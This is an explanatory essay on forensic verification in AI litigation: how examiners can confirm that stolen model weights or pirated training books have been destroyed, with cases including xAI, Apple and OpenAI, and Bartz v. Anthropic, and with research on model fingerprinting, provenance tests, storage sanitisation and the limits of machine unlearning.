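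xAI had a fair argument for using its own expert. Li was due to start at OpenAI on 19 August, and arguing over a neutral could have used up days in which he might have copied the files again. xAI's staff could also recognise an edited or renamed piece of Grok's code much faster than an outsider. And after the missing password and undisclosed accounts, it had good reason to distrust any process that depended on Li's cooperation. But Lin could have met the concern about speed by having Li hand over his devices and passwords at once to a temporary custodian, and giving the parties a week to choose an examiner. Cost was not much of an obstacle either. xAI was a well-funded company that said it had spent billions on its technology, and by its account Li had just sold about $7 million of its shares.

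A neutral examiner would have made the search fairer to Li, but probably no more complete. The examiner could not have made Li reveal a password that he had a constitutional right to withhold, and Lin could not have promised Li that prosecutors would never obtain what he gave the examiner.

Apple and OpenAI can both afford good experts to check each other's work, so they have less need of a neutral examiner to find mistakes. A neutral could still save time by making the images and extracting a single timeline of when each file was opened, copied or deleted. The companies' experts could then argue about what the timeline meant. As of October, Apple was due to receive images that the defendants had collected, so it could still question which devices they had chosen and how they had copied them. For this reason, the judge in Trace3 let the plaintiff have the devices imaged again by a neutral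 examiner.

OpenAI would also have benefited from keeping Apple's expert away from unrelated hardware plans. Apple might reasonably reply that OpenAI could keep developing its product during the months needed to agree on a neutral and a protocol. OpenAI's promise not to use the disputed information reduces that risk, but Apple can't easily check whether OpenAI's engineers are keeping it. Checking would take an expert in batteries or metal finishing, much like the software expert at Uber.

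On 14 October, OpenAI told the court that a former employee had taken confidential files about an unreleased product to Apple, and asked for time to investigate and perhaps bring claims of its own (Law360's *OpenAI Tells Court Ex-Worker Took Confidential Files To Apple*). OpenAI alleges that the employee sent more than a hundred files to personal accounts before returning to Apple, according to Bot Mutiny. Apple says it could not find any of OpenAI's confidential information. OpenAI is therefore being asked to trust Apple's own search, the kind of assurance Apple has refused to accept from OpenAI. This gives both companies another reason to consider a single neutral examiner, who could search both under the same rules. Neither company could easily object to terms it wanted to impose on the other.

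## Checking that model weights are gone

The searches in the xAI and Apple disputes were for code, documents and designs, but an engineer could also take a finished model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who has the weights and the matching code can run the model without paying to train it. Suppose an engineer takes a language model's weights to a rival, the rival builds a product on them, and a court orders the rival to destroy every copy.

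A model with 70 billion weights takes up about 140 GB at 16 bits, or two bytes, per weight. Quantisation, which stores each weight at lower precision, can shrink it to about 35 GB at 4 bits per weight. The smaller version usually answers slightly less well, but it fits on a cheap USB stick.

### Where the copies are

An AI company constantly copies its models during ordinary work, so an examiner would start with a list of the places where copies accumulate.

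| Where copies arise | How they get there | What an examiner would inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints | Training software saves the model at intervals, so that a crash does not waste weeks of work | Training storage, and job records showing which model each run loaded |
| Serving machines | Each group of chips that answers users' requests loads its own copy, often from a local disk | Local disks, software packages that include the weights, and deployment records |
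| Backups | Scheduled jobs copy whole storage systems | Backup catalogues, retention settings and tapes |
| Cloud hosts | The storage service keeps old versions or duplicates files in another region | Version histories, replication settings, access logs and bills |
| Customers | The rival supplies the model for customers to run themselves | Contracts, download logs and the customers' own systems |
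| Fine-tuned versions | Engineers train the model further for a particular job and save the result | The company's list of models, and tests of descent on each one |
| Personal devices | Staff take a copy home to experiment with | Records of USB drives and personal cloud accounts |

Some of these copies are easy to overlook. Switching off a server clears the weights from its working memory but not from its disk. A fine-tuned version may be a complete 140 GB model or an adapter, a much smaller file of adjustments that works only with the original weights. Deleting those weights disables the adapter only until someone gets another copy of them. Copies sold to customers are harder to deal with, because the court's order may not bind a company that bought the model without knowing where it came from.

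The list also has to cover storage that nobody thinks holds the model. Suppose the rival has 10 petabytes of storage, which is 10 million GB. An examiner reading 10 GB per second would need about 11.6 days. Ten machines, each reading at that speed, would finish in about 28 hours if the storage system could keep up. During that time, an employee could move a copy from unread storage to storage the examiner has already checked, so the examiner would want to freeze the storage first, or at least record every change.

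An examiner can often check a model file without reading all of it. Many AI companies store weights in a format called safetensors, which puts a list of the model's tensors at the start of each file. A tensor is a grid of numbers, and a large model has hundreds of them. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) describes a tool that reads these lists and then samples the weights. For a model with 7 billion weights, it reads 100 to 300 MB instead of about 15 GB, and takes about two minutes. The method works on files that look like models, but if someone has encrypted the weights, the examiner cannot read the list or sample the numbers, and can only ask the rival what the file is and demand the key.

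### What survives a change to the weights

The examiner also needs to recognise altered copies. A hash value identifies only exact copies of a file, so it misses a copy with any of the changes below. The examiner can instead treat each model's weights as one long list of numbers and compute the cosine similarity of the two lists, which is 1 if they are proportional and close to 0 if they are unrelated. The examiner can also look for a model fingerprint, a measurable feature of the weights or behaviour that should survive at least some changes.

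Converting a model from safetensors to GGUF, a format popular for running models on personal computers, can leave the values of its weights nearly unchanged. But the standard converter rearranges some rows in models from Meta's Llama family. An examiner who did not know this could wrongly conclude that those weights had changed. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool reverses the rearrangement before comparing the weights.

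Quantising a model to 4 bits rounds its weights, which changes almost every number, but only slightly. When Bin Adil and Aamir compared a 4-bit copy of a Mistral model with its original, the cosine similarity was 0.998, against 0.003 for an unrelated model of the same shape. Their tool could not unpack GPTQ, another common 4-bit format, but it still ranked the right parent model first using other signals. At 4 bits or fewer, the tool also has difficulty distinguishing a quantised copy from a lightly fine-tuned one. That distinction would matter if the order covered copies but not models derived from them.

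A little fine-tuning barely changes a model's weights. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a cosine similarity of 0.9986 between Llama 2 and Vicuna, a chat model made by fine-tuning Llama 2 on about 370 million tokens, or pieces of words. For Code Llama, which had 500 billion tokens of further training, the similarity fell to 0.53. That is still far above the average of 0.03 for unrelated models, so an examiner should compare a score with that average as well as with a perfect match.

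**Merging.** Engineers can combine several models by averaging their weights. If the models started from the same base, an examiner who has the candidates can often work out the proportions. Write *x*₀ for the base's weights, *x*₁ and *x*₂ for two fine-tuned versions, and *y* for the suspected merge. The examiner looks for the shares *a* and *b* that best fit

*y* − *x*₀ = *a*(*x*₁ − *x*₀) + *b*(*x*₂ − *x*₀).

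Unless the base model is subtracted, the models are too alike to separate. Bin Adil and Aamir tried the subtraction on a published merge of three models with shares of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, and recovered 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. Their tool still labelled the result ambiguous, because two of the three models were very similar and the merging method had added noise.

**Reordering neurons.** A neuron is a unit that computes one value from the values in the layer before it. Suppose three neurons produce the values *a*, *b* and *c*, and the next layer adds them up as 2*a* + 5*b* + 3*c*. Someone can store the neurons in the order *b*, *c*, *a* and change the next layer's weights to 5, 3, 2. The model gives the same answers, but the numbers are in different places. Tang and colleagues found that thorough reordering cut the direct similarity between a model and its own copy to 0.09 for one model and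 0.04 for another. Reordering takes almost no computation and no training, so a rival could easily use it to hide a stolen model.

Tang and colleagues' own fingerprint was hardly affected, scoring 0.997 for both models. The method runs the two models on the same 200 short texts and measures how strongly each layer changes the internal representation of the text. Moving the neurons around does not affect the size of those changes. The method also matched models to heavily pruned versions of themselves, from which developers had removed many neurons and layers.

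**Distillation.** The rival trains another model, the student, on answers from the stolen one, the teacher. The student need not contain any of the teacher's weights, so comparing weights cannot reveal the connection. An examiner may be able to detect it from what the student has learned. In *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026) measure how well the student predicts each possible teacher's answers and compare this with how well an earlier version of the student does. For example, if the student's prediction error is 1.4 on answers from the owner's model, down from 2.1 for the earlier version, but 1.8 on answers from another company's model, down from only 2.0, this points to the owner's model as the teacher.

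In controlled experiments with 19 students and four candidate teachers, this method identified the right teacher every time. Without the earlier version for comparison, the same measure of prediction error did little better than guessing for one teacher and failed completely for the other two. A court could order the rival to hand over any earlier versions it had kept. The experiments covered only students with a single teacher, and Rawat and colleagues leave students with several to later work. *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models* (2025) proposes a method that needs the student's weights but not the teacher's, which would suit an owner reluctant to give its model to an examiner.

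The three methods compare roughly as follows.

| Change | Hash value of the file | Direct comparison of tensors | Model fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| New file format | Fails | Works once the software can read both formats | Works |
| Quantisation | Fails | Usually works after unpacking the numbers | Works |
| Fine-tuning | Fails | Works, but less clearly after very long training | The best methods work |
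| Merging | Fails | Usually works, and may reveal the proportions | Usually works, with lower scores |
| Reordering of neurons | Fails | Fails unless the software first realigns the neurons | Works if the designers allowed for it |
| Distillation | Fails | Fails | Fingerprints of the weights fail; tests of behaviour sometimes work |

Fingerprints can also produce false matches. Tang and colleagues tested six methods on 98 related pairs of models and 672 unrelated pairs, counting any score of at least 0.5 as a match. (One method could not read quantised models, so it was tested on fewer pairs.) Their own method made no mistakes. REEF, an older method, found every related pair but also matched all 672 unrelated pairs, because models that learn from similar text can represent it in similar ways.

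A public dispute in July 2025 showed why similarity scores need a baseline. According to Bin Adil and Aamir, an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between features of Huawei's Pangu Pro model and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. People argued for days about what the figure meant, until someone compared it with the range for unrelated models, about 0.3 to 0.7. Huawei denied that its model derived from Alibaba's, the group's analysis disappeared from the internet, and no neutral party could repeat the calculation. A court could avoid most of that argument by giving a neutral forensic examiner both sets of weights.

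### A statistical test of descent

A court will want to know how often a test is wrong. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test whose false-match rate can be calculated exactly under certain conditions. It works because the order of neurons within a layer is arbitrary. A model's weights start as random numbers, and ordinary training methods treat every neuron alike. Neuron 17 in one model is therefore no more likely to resemble neuron 17 in an independently trained model than to resemble any other neuron in that layer. In a copy, even a fine-tuned one, neuron 17 usually still resembles the original's neuron 17 most closely.

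The test works in five steps:

1. Take the same layer from both models and compute the cosine similarity between every neuron in one and every neuron in the other.
2. Pair up the neurons so that the total similarity is as high as possible.
3. Measure how closely the pairing follows the original order, using Spearman's rank correlation. This is 1 if every neuron pairs with the neuron of the same number, and around 0 if the pairing is random.
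4. Calculate the p-value, the probability that two independent models would give a correlation at least that high.
5. Repeat this for each layer and combine the p-values into one.

Here is how the pairing might look for a tiny layer of five neurons.

| Neuron in the owner's model | Best match in a suspected copy | Best match in an unrelated model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 5 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 |
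| 4 | 5 | 4 |
| 5 | 4 | 2 |

For *h* neurons, the rank correlation is 1 − 6*D*/(*h*(*h*² − 1)), where *D* is the sum of the squared differences between the paired numbers. Only the last two neurons have swapped places in the suspected copy, so *D* is 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/120, or 0.9. In the unrelated model, *D* is 26 and the correlation is −0.3. Five neurons can be paired in 120 ways, five of which give a correlation of 0.9 or more, so the p-value for the suspected copy is about 4 per cent.

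That would be weak evidence, but a real layer may have more than 14,000 neurons, and a real model has dozens of layers. Combining the results from all the layers makes the test much stronger. If each of 32 layers gave an unremarkable p-value of 0.1, the combined p-value would be less than one in 50 million.

Zhu and colleagues tried the test on all 210 pairs of 21 models that share the design of the 7-billion-weight Llama. It detected all 69 related pairs, with p-values too small for the computer to represent. One of the related models had been trained on a further 750 billion tokens. They also tested models the size of the one in this example. Miqu-70B, a model from the French company Mistral that had leaked online, was clearly related to Llama 2 70B. Two other models of that size gave p-values above 0.5, as unrelated models often would.

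For independent models, the p-values should spread evenly between 0 and 1, so an examiner who accused the rival whenever the p-value fell below 5 per cent would be wrong about one independent model in twenty. However, the related pairs gave such small p-values that the examiner could set the threshold at one in a billion and still catch all of them. The guarantee against false matches depends on how the owner trained its own model, which the owner can document, so the examiner does not have to trust anything the rival says about its training.

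A rival could defeat this version of the test by reordering the neurons, so Zhu and colleagues designed a second one. In many language models, each neuron in certain layers has two separate sets of incoming weights, and anyone who reorders one set has to reorder the other in the same way to keep the model working. The second version pairs up the neurons twice, once using each set, and checks whether the pairings agree. If the rival has reordered the neurons, both pairings should show the same reordering.

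The second version also detected every related pair, and still worked after Zhu and colleagues replaced individual layers with new ones trained from scratch to do the same job. It could show which layers Meta had used from Llama 3.1 8B to make a smaller model. Its results behaved like p-values in experiments, but there is no mathematical guarantee that they always will. In one check, the researchers trained two models independently on the same data and compared them at four stages. One comparison gave 0.027, which would have counted as a match under the usual 5 per cent threshold. This is another reason to use a much stricter threshold.

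A match does not show that the rival stole anything, because the test can't distinguish a copy of the owner's model from a model that shares an ancestor with it. If both companies had started from Llama 2, which Meta released publicly, their models would match even if neither had seen the other's work. The examiner would then have to compare the changes each company made to Llama 2. The test also treats a distilled model as independent of its teacher.

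### Testing a model through its answers

Both versions of that test need the weights of both models, so an examiner who can only send questions to the rival's product needs a different method. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) prompt the suspect model and its possible parent with the openings of many random texts and count how often both choose the same next token. They repeat the comparison between the suspect and control models that are not its parents. If the suspect agrees with the possible parent significantly more than with any control, the test classifies the suspect as derived from that possible parent.

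Suppose the rival's product agrees with the owner's model on 1,500 of 3,000 prompts, and with the closest control on 1,200. Chance alone would almost never produce a gap that large, but the gap would be weak evidence of copying if the controls were poorly chosen. Two medical models may agree because both were trained on medical material, so an examiner needs other medical models as controls.

Nikolić and colleagues tried the test on more than 600 public models with up to 4 billion weights. With 3,000 prompts, 90 to 95 per cent of its reported matches were correct, and it found 80 to 90 per cent of the models descended from a candidate parent. With more prompts, it found more of these models but also reported more false matches, because it began to pick up similarities unrelated to descent. They did not try it against a rival that was changing its answers to avoid detection.

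These error rates are a much bigger problem for verifying destruction than for investigating a suspected theft. An investigator can drop a doubtful case, but an examiner who certifies that a product no longer uses the weights needs to have missed nothing. A test that misses 10 to 20 per cent of derived models isn't enough on its own to support that certificate. Bin Adil and Aamir designed their tool to miss some matches so that it would avoid false accusations. An examiner checking a destruction order should set the threshold lower and investigate every doubtful result by hand.

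More recent work makes somewhat stronger claims. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) reports a fingerprint that matched all 76 derived models in its test to the correct family out of six. The matches were clearest for quantised copies and least clear for merges. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to select a list from a set of candidate models, with a chosen probability that the list includes every true parent among them. Such a list would suit an examiner who has to rule models out, as long as the owner's model is among the candidates.

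With a court order, the examiner can usually take the weights from the machines that serve the product, which is better than testing the product from outside. The examiner should then send the same prompts to those weights and to the public service and compare the answers. Otherwise the rival could hand over a legitimate model and keep using the stolen one. Small differences between the answers would be normal, since different chips round numbers differently.

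The examiner may not need a copy of the owner's model. For Llama 2 70B, Tang and colleagues' fingerprint takes up less than 0.2 MB, while a direct comparison needs the full weights, about 280 GB at the precision they used. The owner could give the examiner the fingerprint and the 200 test texts, so the check would not create another copy of the model, whereas Stroz's review created another copy of Google's files. The texts should stay secret. When the researchers simulated a rival that knew the method, the rival could easily train its model to fail the check on texts it had chosen itself, but the model still matched on the owner's private texts.

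### Erasing the storage

Once the examiner has found the copies, someone has to erase them. The US government's current guidance is Chandramouli and Hibbard (2025), in *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*, which NIST published that September to replace a version from 2014. It defines sanitisation as making access to the data infeasible for a given level of effort. The court or the parties therefore have to decide how determined an attacker to plan for. Cyber Compliance Watch, a website about security rules, describes the three main methods:

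- Clearing overwrites the storage that a user can reach, and protects against simple recovery tools.
- Purging uses stronger techniques, such as a drive's built-in erase command, and protects against laboratory methods.
- Destroying makes the drive unusable, for example by shredding or burning it.

Clearing is probably too weak for weights that may have cost many millions of dollars to produce. Ordinary overwriting does not reach a solid-state drive's spare blocks, which may still hold an old copy of part of the model. NIST says its new guidelines leave most technical details to other standards, chiefly IEEE 2883. An examiner's report should name the standard and the command used on each drive, because "sanitised under the NIST guidelines" could mean several things.

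The guidelines still cover one technique, cryptographic erase, in detail. If a company has encrypted the weights, destroying the key makes them unreadable. A typical key is only 32 bytes, so destroying it takes an instant, whereas overwriting 140 GB on every server takes much longer. Cryptographic erase is also often the only practical choice in a cloud data centre, where a customer can't shred a drive that holds other customers' files.

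Destroying the encryption key works only if every copy of the key is gone. The examiner would have to check the system that issues keys, its backups, any copy held for emergencies, and the logs of who used the key. NIST's revision includes advice on erasing keys and on when a company may rely on keys that someone else manages. Destroying the key also leaves any unencrypted copies intact. Serving machines normally have to decrypt the weights to run the model, so an engineer with access to one could have saved the decrypted weights to another disk.

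Cryptographic erase could help with a problem left over from Gallagher v. Skriptchenko, where the expert kept a full copy of everything erased. A court could have the examiner encrypt the evidence copy of the weights and give the key to the court. When the case ended, the court would destroy the key.

### Proofs of secure erasure

Computer scientists have also looked for ways to prove remotely that a device has erased its memory. In a proof of secure erasure, a verifier makes the device fill its memory with new data and then answer a question that requires all of that data. Suppose a machine has 160 GB of storage and the weights take up 140 GB. The verifier sends 160 GB of random numbers, then a key, and asks for a short value computed from the key and all the numbers. If the machine still holds the weights, it has room for only 20 GB of the numbers and can't compute the value. Keeping even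 a 35 GB version of the model would leave too little room.

The machine could still cheat by passing the random numbers to a second computer, which would work out the answer while the first keeps the weights. Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues (2024), in *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements*, note that outside help easily defeats such protocols, so most designs assume that the device has no contact with anyone else. Their own protocols instead require quick replies, on the assumption that contacting an outside helper would take too long. That assumption would be hard to defend in a data centre, where machines have very fast connections to each other.

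The technique is also far from ready for use on large models. Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols*, tested seven protocols on three small devices of the kind found in household gadgets. They erased 2 to 8 KB at a time, which took about 1 to 31 seconds with the fastest settings. The weights in this example are about 17 million times larger than 8 KB. In these tests, the protocols that resist outside help guaranteed the erasure of only 90 per cent of the memory. On a server with 1,000 GB of storage, the remaining 10 per cent could hold two 4-bit copies of the model.

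The designers mainly wanted to remove malicious software from cheap devices. Gil-Pons and colleagues say that this line of work is not meant to make erasure irreversible against advanced forensic methods. Even a perfect proof would show only that one device had overwritten its memory by a certain time, and the rival could have copied the weights to another drive before then. An examiner with physical access to the machine can get much the same assurance more easily by disconnecting it and running the drive's own erase command.

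### Large files and cheap copying

In some ways weights are easier to track than the price lists and customer files in earlier cases. A 140 GB model is much larger than most office documents, and running it for many users takes expensive chips, usually in a data centre that keeps detailed records. Access logs may show who downloaded the model, job records may show which machines loaded it, and storage bills may reveal a copy that nobody mentioned. Nobody can memorise the model's 70 billion numbers the way an engineer can memorise a price. Weights can also still give a clear match in a test of descent after months of further training, whereas an edited price list can escape a hash search.

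These advantages are greatest inside a well-run company that has kept its logs. A 4-bit copy takes less than five minutes to send over an ordinary one-gigabit-per-second office connection. In a data centre that moves petabytes every week, a transfer of 35 GB would hardly stand out, especially if someone split it into pieces. Encryption hides the contents of the transfer, and many systems delete their logs after a few months. A copy on a server abroad may be beyond the court's practical reach, much as Wang's laptop was in OmniGen v. Wang after he took it to China. If the weights have leaked publicly, as Miqu-70B's did, no order against one company will remove them.

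An owner can search public model-sharing sites for descendants of its model. Hugging Face, the largest, had about 2.9 million model repositories in July 2026. Bin Adil and Aamir cite research finding that more than 60 per cent of its models list no parent, so the owner would have to test the weights rather than rely on the labels. Fingerprinting every repository at two minutes each would take one machine about 11 years, though the owner could skip models that are far too small and divide the rest among many machines. The search can find published copies, but not one that a rival is running privately.

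## Checking that training data is gone

A company that trained a model on someone else's books may have to show that it has destroyed its stored copies and that they no longer affect the model. An examiner can check the first claim in much the same way as for customer files or model weights, by listing the places where copies accumulate and searching them. The second is much harder to check because, although a model may be able to reproduce parts of a book, it doesn't store the book as a file that an examiner could find and delete.

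### From e-book to training data

Suppose an AI company downloads an e-book of 80,000 words. One program extracts the text, and another removes page numbers, repeated headers and often the copyright page. A tokeniser then replaces words and parts of words, called tokens, with numbers, the only input a language model can use. The company joins the result to thousands of other books in large files called shards. At four bytes per token, this book takes up about 0.4 MB, so a 1 GB shard could hold more than 2,000 like it. Engineers then filter the shards and blend them with web pages and code to make the mixture the model learns from.

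| Form of the book | Does the e-book's hash value find it? | What an examiner could use instead |
|---|---|---|
| Downloaded e-book | Yes | – |
| Extracted or cleaned text | No | Near-duplicate matching, or filenames if the company kept them |
| Tokenised shard | No | The company's tokeniser, to turn the numbers back into text |
| Filtered mixture | No | Records of which shards went in, and matching of short passages |
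| Backup | Only if the backup stores the file whole | The backup catalogue, or a restored copy |
| Search index or output filter | No | Interviews with engineers about the text their tools rely on |

The examiner can regain some of the precision of hashing by repeating the company's steps. The same versions of the cleaning program and tokeniser should turn the e-book into the same sequence of numbers, and the examiner can search the shards for that sequence. This fails if the company has lost or changed the programs.

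Near-duplicate matching tolerates such changes. The software breaks each text into overlapping runs of, say, three words, then divides the number of runs two texts share by the number of different runs in both texts combined. "She left the keys on the kitchen table before dawn" contains eight runs. Changing "the keys" to "her keys" alters three of them and leaves five. The two versions have 11 different runs between them, so their similarity is 5/11, or 0.45. Scattered edits matter far less in a whole book. If cleaning changes 500 of a book's 80,000 words, it alters at most 1,500 runs, and the similarity stays at about 0.96.

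Comparing every run in a huge collection would take too long, so the software usually keeps a small sample. It applies a hash function to all the runs in a text and stores only the lowest value. The probability that two texts have the same lowest value equals their similarity. So if the software repeats this with 100 different hash functions, the lowest values for the two versions of the book should match for about 96 of them.

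This measure is misleading if the company has cut the book into pieces. A 2,000-word passage contains only about 2.5 per cent of the book's runs, so its similarity to the whole book is 0.025 even if the company copied the passage word for word. The examiner should instead measure the share of the passage's runs that appear in the book, which here is 100 per cent.

A match shows that the company has the words but not where it got them. This would be a practical problem for anyone checking the promise in Bartz v. Anthropic, the largest an AI company has made so far to destroy training data.

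### The destruction terms in Bartz v. Anthropic

Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, downloaded books from several pirate libraries. A co-founder downloaded 196,640 books from a collection called Books3 in early 2021, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Class Certification* (2025). Books3 stored each book as extracted text paired with a filename, so a search for the hash values of the original e-books would not have found them. Anthropic (2026) later admitted in a court filing that it also downloaded books from Library Genesis (LibGen) and Pirate Library Mirror (PiLiMi) in 2021 and 2022.

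Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued Anthropic in August 2024. In June 2025, Judge Alsup, who had also heard Waymo v. Uber, ruled that Anthropic could train on their books but had violated their rights by keeping pirated copies in a library. IAPP's *What the proposed Anthropic copyright settlement could mean* quotes his finding that "hundreds of engineers" could make copies from that library. An examiner would therefore have to search many engineers' working folders as well as the library.

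Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion and to destroy the pirated files. The *Class Action Settlement Agreement* (2025) deals with destruction in a single paragraph, which has these effects:

| Material | Must Anthropic destroy it? |
|---|---|
| Original files from LibGen and PiLiMi | Yes |
| Copies that originate from those files | Yes, which should include cleaned text, shards and backups |
| Scans of the same books, and copies of the scans | No |
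| Books3 | The paragraph does not mention it |
| Files that Anthropic has an existing legal duty to preserve, or must keep under a court order | Not if destroying them would breach the duty or order |
| Trained models | The paragraph does not mention them |

Anthropic had 30 days from final judgment to delete the material, and then had to certify in writing to the authors' lawyers (Class Counsel) that it had done so. The paragraph that sets these requirements gives no role to an outside examiner. It does not require Anthropic to list what it deleted, name the systems it searched or explain how it looked for altered copies.

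A new judge approved these terms on 20 July 2026 in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026). One author had objected that Anthropic should also have to delete its AI models. The judge overruled the objection because the request went beyond the settlement, and pointed to Anthropic's statement that no part of the LibGen or PiLiMi datasets was in the training data of any commercially released model. That statement is a contractual assurance, and the agreement does not provide for anyone to test it. But the court kept the power to enforce the settlement, so Class Counsel could ask for an examination if they had reason to doubt the certificate.

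On 19 August, thirty days after the judgment, Anthropic filed an amended counterclaim against Daniel Gilbert, co-author of *Hacking World of Warcraft*. Gilbert had left the settlement to sue separately and wants the court to order destruction. According to PayAuthors' *Anthropic says it halted a 2022 training run* (2026), a summary on a website that follows AI copyright cases, Anthropic said it still used LibGen text as reference data in a filter that blocks model output matching existing text.

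Such a filter helps authors because it stops a model from reproducing their books, but it needs some form of the text to compare against. It is unclear whether Anthropic's filter includes any books covered by the settlement. If it stores readable passages from them, those passages look like copies made from the pirated files. It is less clear that a list of hash values for short passages would count as a copy. The duty to preserve evidence could justify keeping the text, but would not obviously justify using it. An outside examiner could have resolved these points by inspecting the filter. A search of the training storage alone might have missed it.

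Anthropic probably still has to keep some of the files as evidence. Authors made 350 valid requests to leave the settlement, covering 1,802 of about 482,000 books, and several are suing. In October Anthropic asked the court to pause part of the discovery in these cases (PayAuthors, *Anthropic asks the court to pause discovery*, 2026). The pause would cover claims that Anthropic removed copyright information from books and uploaded pieces of them while downloading through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system. The judge is due to hear Anthropic's motions to dismiss on 17 December.

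If a cleaning program strips out copyright pages, an examiner who searches for an author's name may miss the book. Strangers may also hold copies if the company uploaded pieces of a book, and no order against the company would cover those copies.

A group of music publishers opposing Anthropic in another case should also have copies. In September 2025 a magistrate judge ordered the company to give them the text and metadata of its LibGen and PiLiMi datasets, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge orders Anthropic to give music publishers the text and metadata* (2026). The settlement's destruction terms bind only Anthropic, so someone will have to deal with the publishers' copies separately.

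Class Counsel's *Status Report* (2026), filed on 2 September, accounts for the settlement money to the cent but does not mention the destruction. Anthropic had to send the certificate to Class Counsel rather than the court, so the omission is not evidence that the company missed the deadline.

A certificate would be more useful to the authors if it listed the files Anthropic had erased separately from those it was keeping as evidence, along with where the retained files were and who could open them. Facebook accepted similar promises from Cambridge Analytica without such details, and they proved wrong. Anthropic has more reason to be careful because it made its promise under a court's supervision, but even a company acting in good faith could still miss a shard that everyone has forgotten.

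An examiner would also have to distinguish pirated text from scanned text. Anthropic says it later bought a print copy of Gilbert's book for training, and it may keep scans of the books in the settlement. Near-duplicate matching would flag both versions. Scanning software makes characteristic mistakes, such as reading "modern" as "modem", while an e-book may carry formatting codes or a publisher's typing errors. Careful cleaning could remove most of these differences, and the examiner would then need records showing which file each shard came from.

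### Searching OpenAI's training data

The newspapers suing OpenAI in New York got much closer access to training data than the Bartz settlement provides for. The New York Times sued in December 2023, and the Daily News and other papers followed. OpenAI let their lawyers and experts search its training datasets for copied articles on two virtual machines (computers simulated by software). The newspapers ran their own search programs on the data, which stayed in an environment that OpenAI controlled.

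In a letter to the court on 20 November 2024, the newspapers said they had spent more than 150 hours searching since the start of the month. On 14 November, OpenAI engineers had erased the newspapers' programs and search results from one of the machines. OpenAI recovered much of the material, but not the folder structure or the original filenames. The newspapers said this made the recovered results useless for working out where OpenAI had used their articles, and that their experts had to redo about a week's work.

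The newspapers said they had no reason to think the deletion was intentional. OpenAI blamed a configuration change that the newspapers had requested, said the affected drive was meant only for temporary storage, and denied that any files were lost. Whichever account is right, the arrangement was weak because OpenAI's engineers could erase the newspapers' work.

With a few changes, this would be a good way to give a neutral forensic examiner access. The examiner could read the datasets where they are, so nobody would have to make another copy of several terabytes of disputed text. The company could not alter the examiner's programs or results, and the examiner would back them up every day to storage outside the company's control. A frozen list of files, with a hash value for each, would show whether anyone had changed the data between two searches.

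The examiner would also need a complete list of the company's datasets, including backups, abandoned projects and engineers' own folders. OpenAI had told authors in related litigation that it deleted two collections of books in 2022, before any of them sued. Searching the remaining datasets could not show what those collections had contained. The newspapers were looking for evidence of copying, but an examiner checking a deletion has to be much more thorough, because one overlooked shard would make the certificate wrong.

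### Why a model that seems to have forgotten may not have

Once the stored books are gone, the company may claim that its model has unlearned them. Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data. Common methods train the model to do badly on the unwanted text, continue training it on everything else, or alternate between the two.

Asking a model about a book does not reliably show whether it was trained on that book. A model that was not trained on it may answer correctly from reviews and fan sites, while one that was may retain the contents but have learned to withhold them. Statistical tests for training membership check whether a model predicts a particular text suspiciously well, but a low score does not prove that the text was absent from training.

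Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that quantising a model can bring back knowledge that unlearning had hidden. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, they applied several unlearning methods to models with 7 billion weights that had been further trained on BBC news articles or the Harry Potter books. With methods designed to protect the model's other abilities, the models retained an average of 21 per cent of the targeted knowledge at full precision, and 83 per cent when quantised to 4 bits per weight.

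The knowledge returns because these methods change the weights only slightly. Suppose a weight is 0.412 after training on a book, and unlearning moves it to 0.397. A 4-bit format allows only 16 values. If those values are 0.1 apart, both numbers round to 0.4, and the change disappears. An 8-bit format allows 256 values, which would be about 0.006 apart over the same range, so the two weights would stay different. In the experiments, 8-bit quantisation mostly left the unlearning intact.

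An examiner should test an unlearned model at several levels of precision. This can expose a bad unlearning method, but a model that passes might still fail a different test.

Even full access to a model's weights is not enough to check that training data is gone. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) shows that two different datasets can produce the same model. For example, a model might have a single weight that moves halfway towards the average of each batch of numbers. If the weight starts at 1 and the batch is 2 and 8, the average is 5 and the weight moves to 3. A batch of 4 and 6 has the same average, so it also moves the weight to 3. A company told to remove 2 and 8 could therefore claim to have trained on 4 and 6 all along and leave the model unchanged.

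A real model has billions of weights, so an exact match is much harder to arrange. But the usual definition of approximate unlearning requires only that the weights be close to those of a model retrained without the data. Thudi and colleagues concluded that outsiders can audit only a company's claim to have used a particular algorithm, and only if that algorithm was designed to be checked. An examiner therefore has to look at what the company did as well as the model it produced.

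Training records list the data used at each step and include weights saved at intervals, so an examiner can rerun selected steps and compare the results. A dishonest company might forge these records too. In *Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) attacked two kinds of check. One reruns the company's record, and the other plants marked examples in the data to see whether the model still reacts to them after unlearning. In one attack, the company retrains on permitted data but picks the batches whose effect most resembles that of the removed data. In another, it writes a plausible record of retraining that never happened. Both attacks depend on the company being free to choose the batches.

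### Newer ways to test unlearning

Researchers have since looked for claims about unlearning that outsiders can test. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) acknowledges that definitions based on a retrained model generally can't be audited, because normally nobody has the retrained model to compare with. It proposes a statistical test of whether a model's outputs are independent of the removed data. Its main theorem shows that a model that meets this standard and remains useful also satisfies the older definition of approximate unlearning. An examiner can measure this independence, but only for the model that the company hands over.

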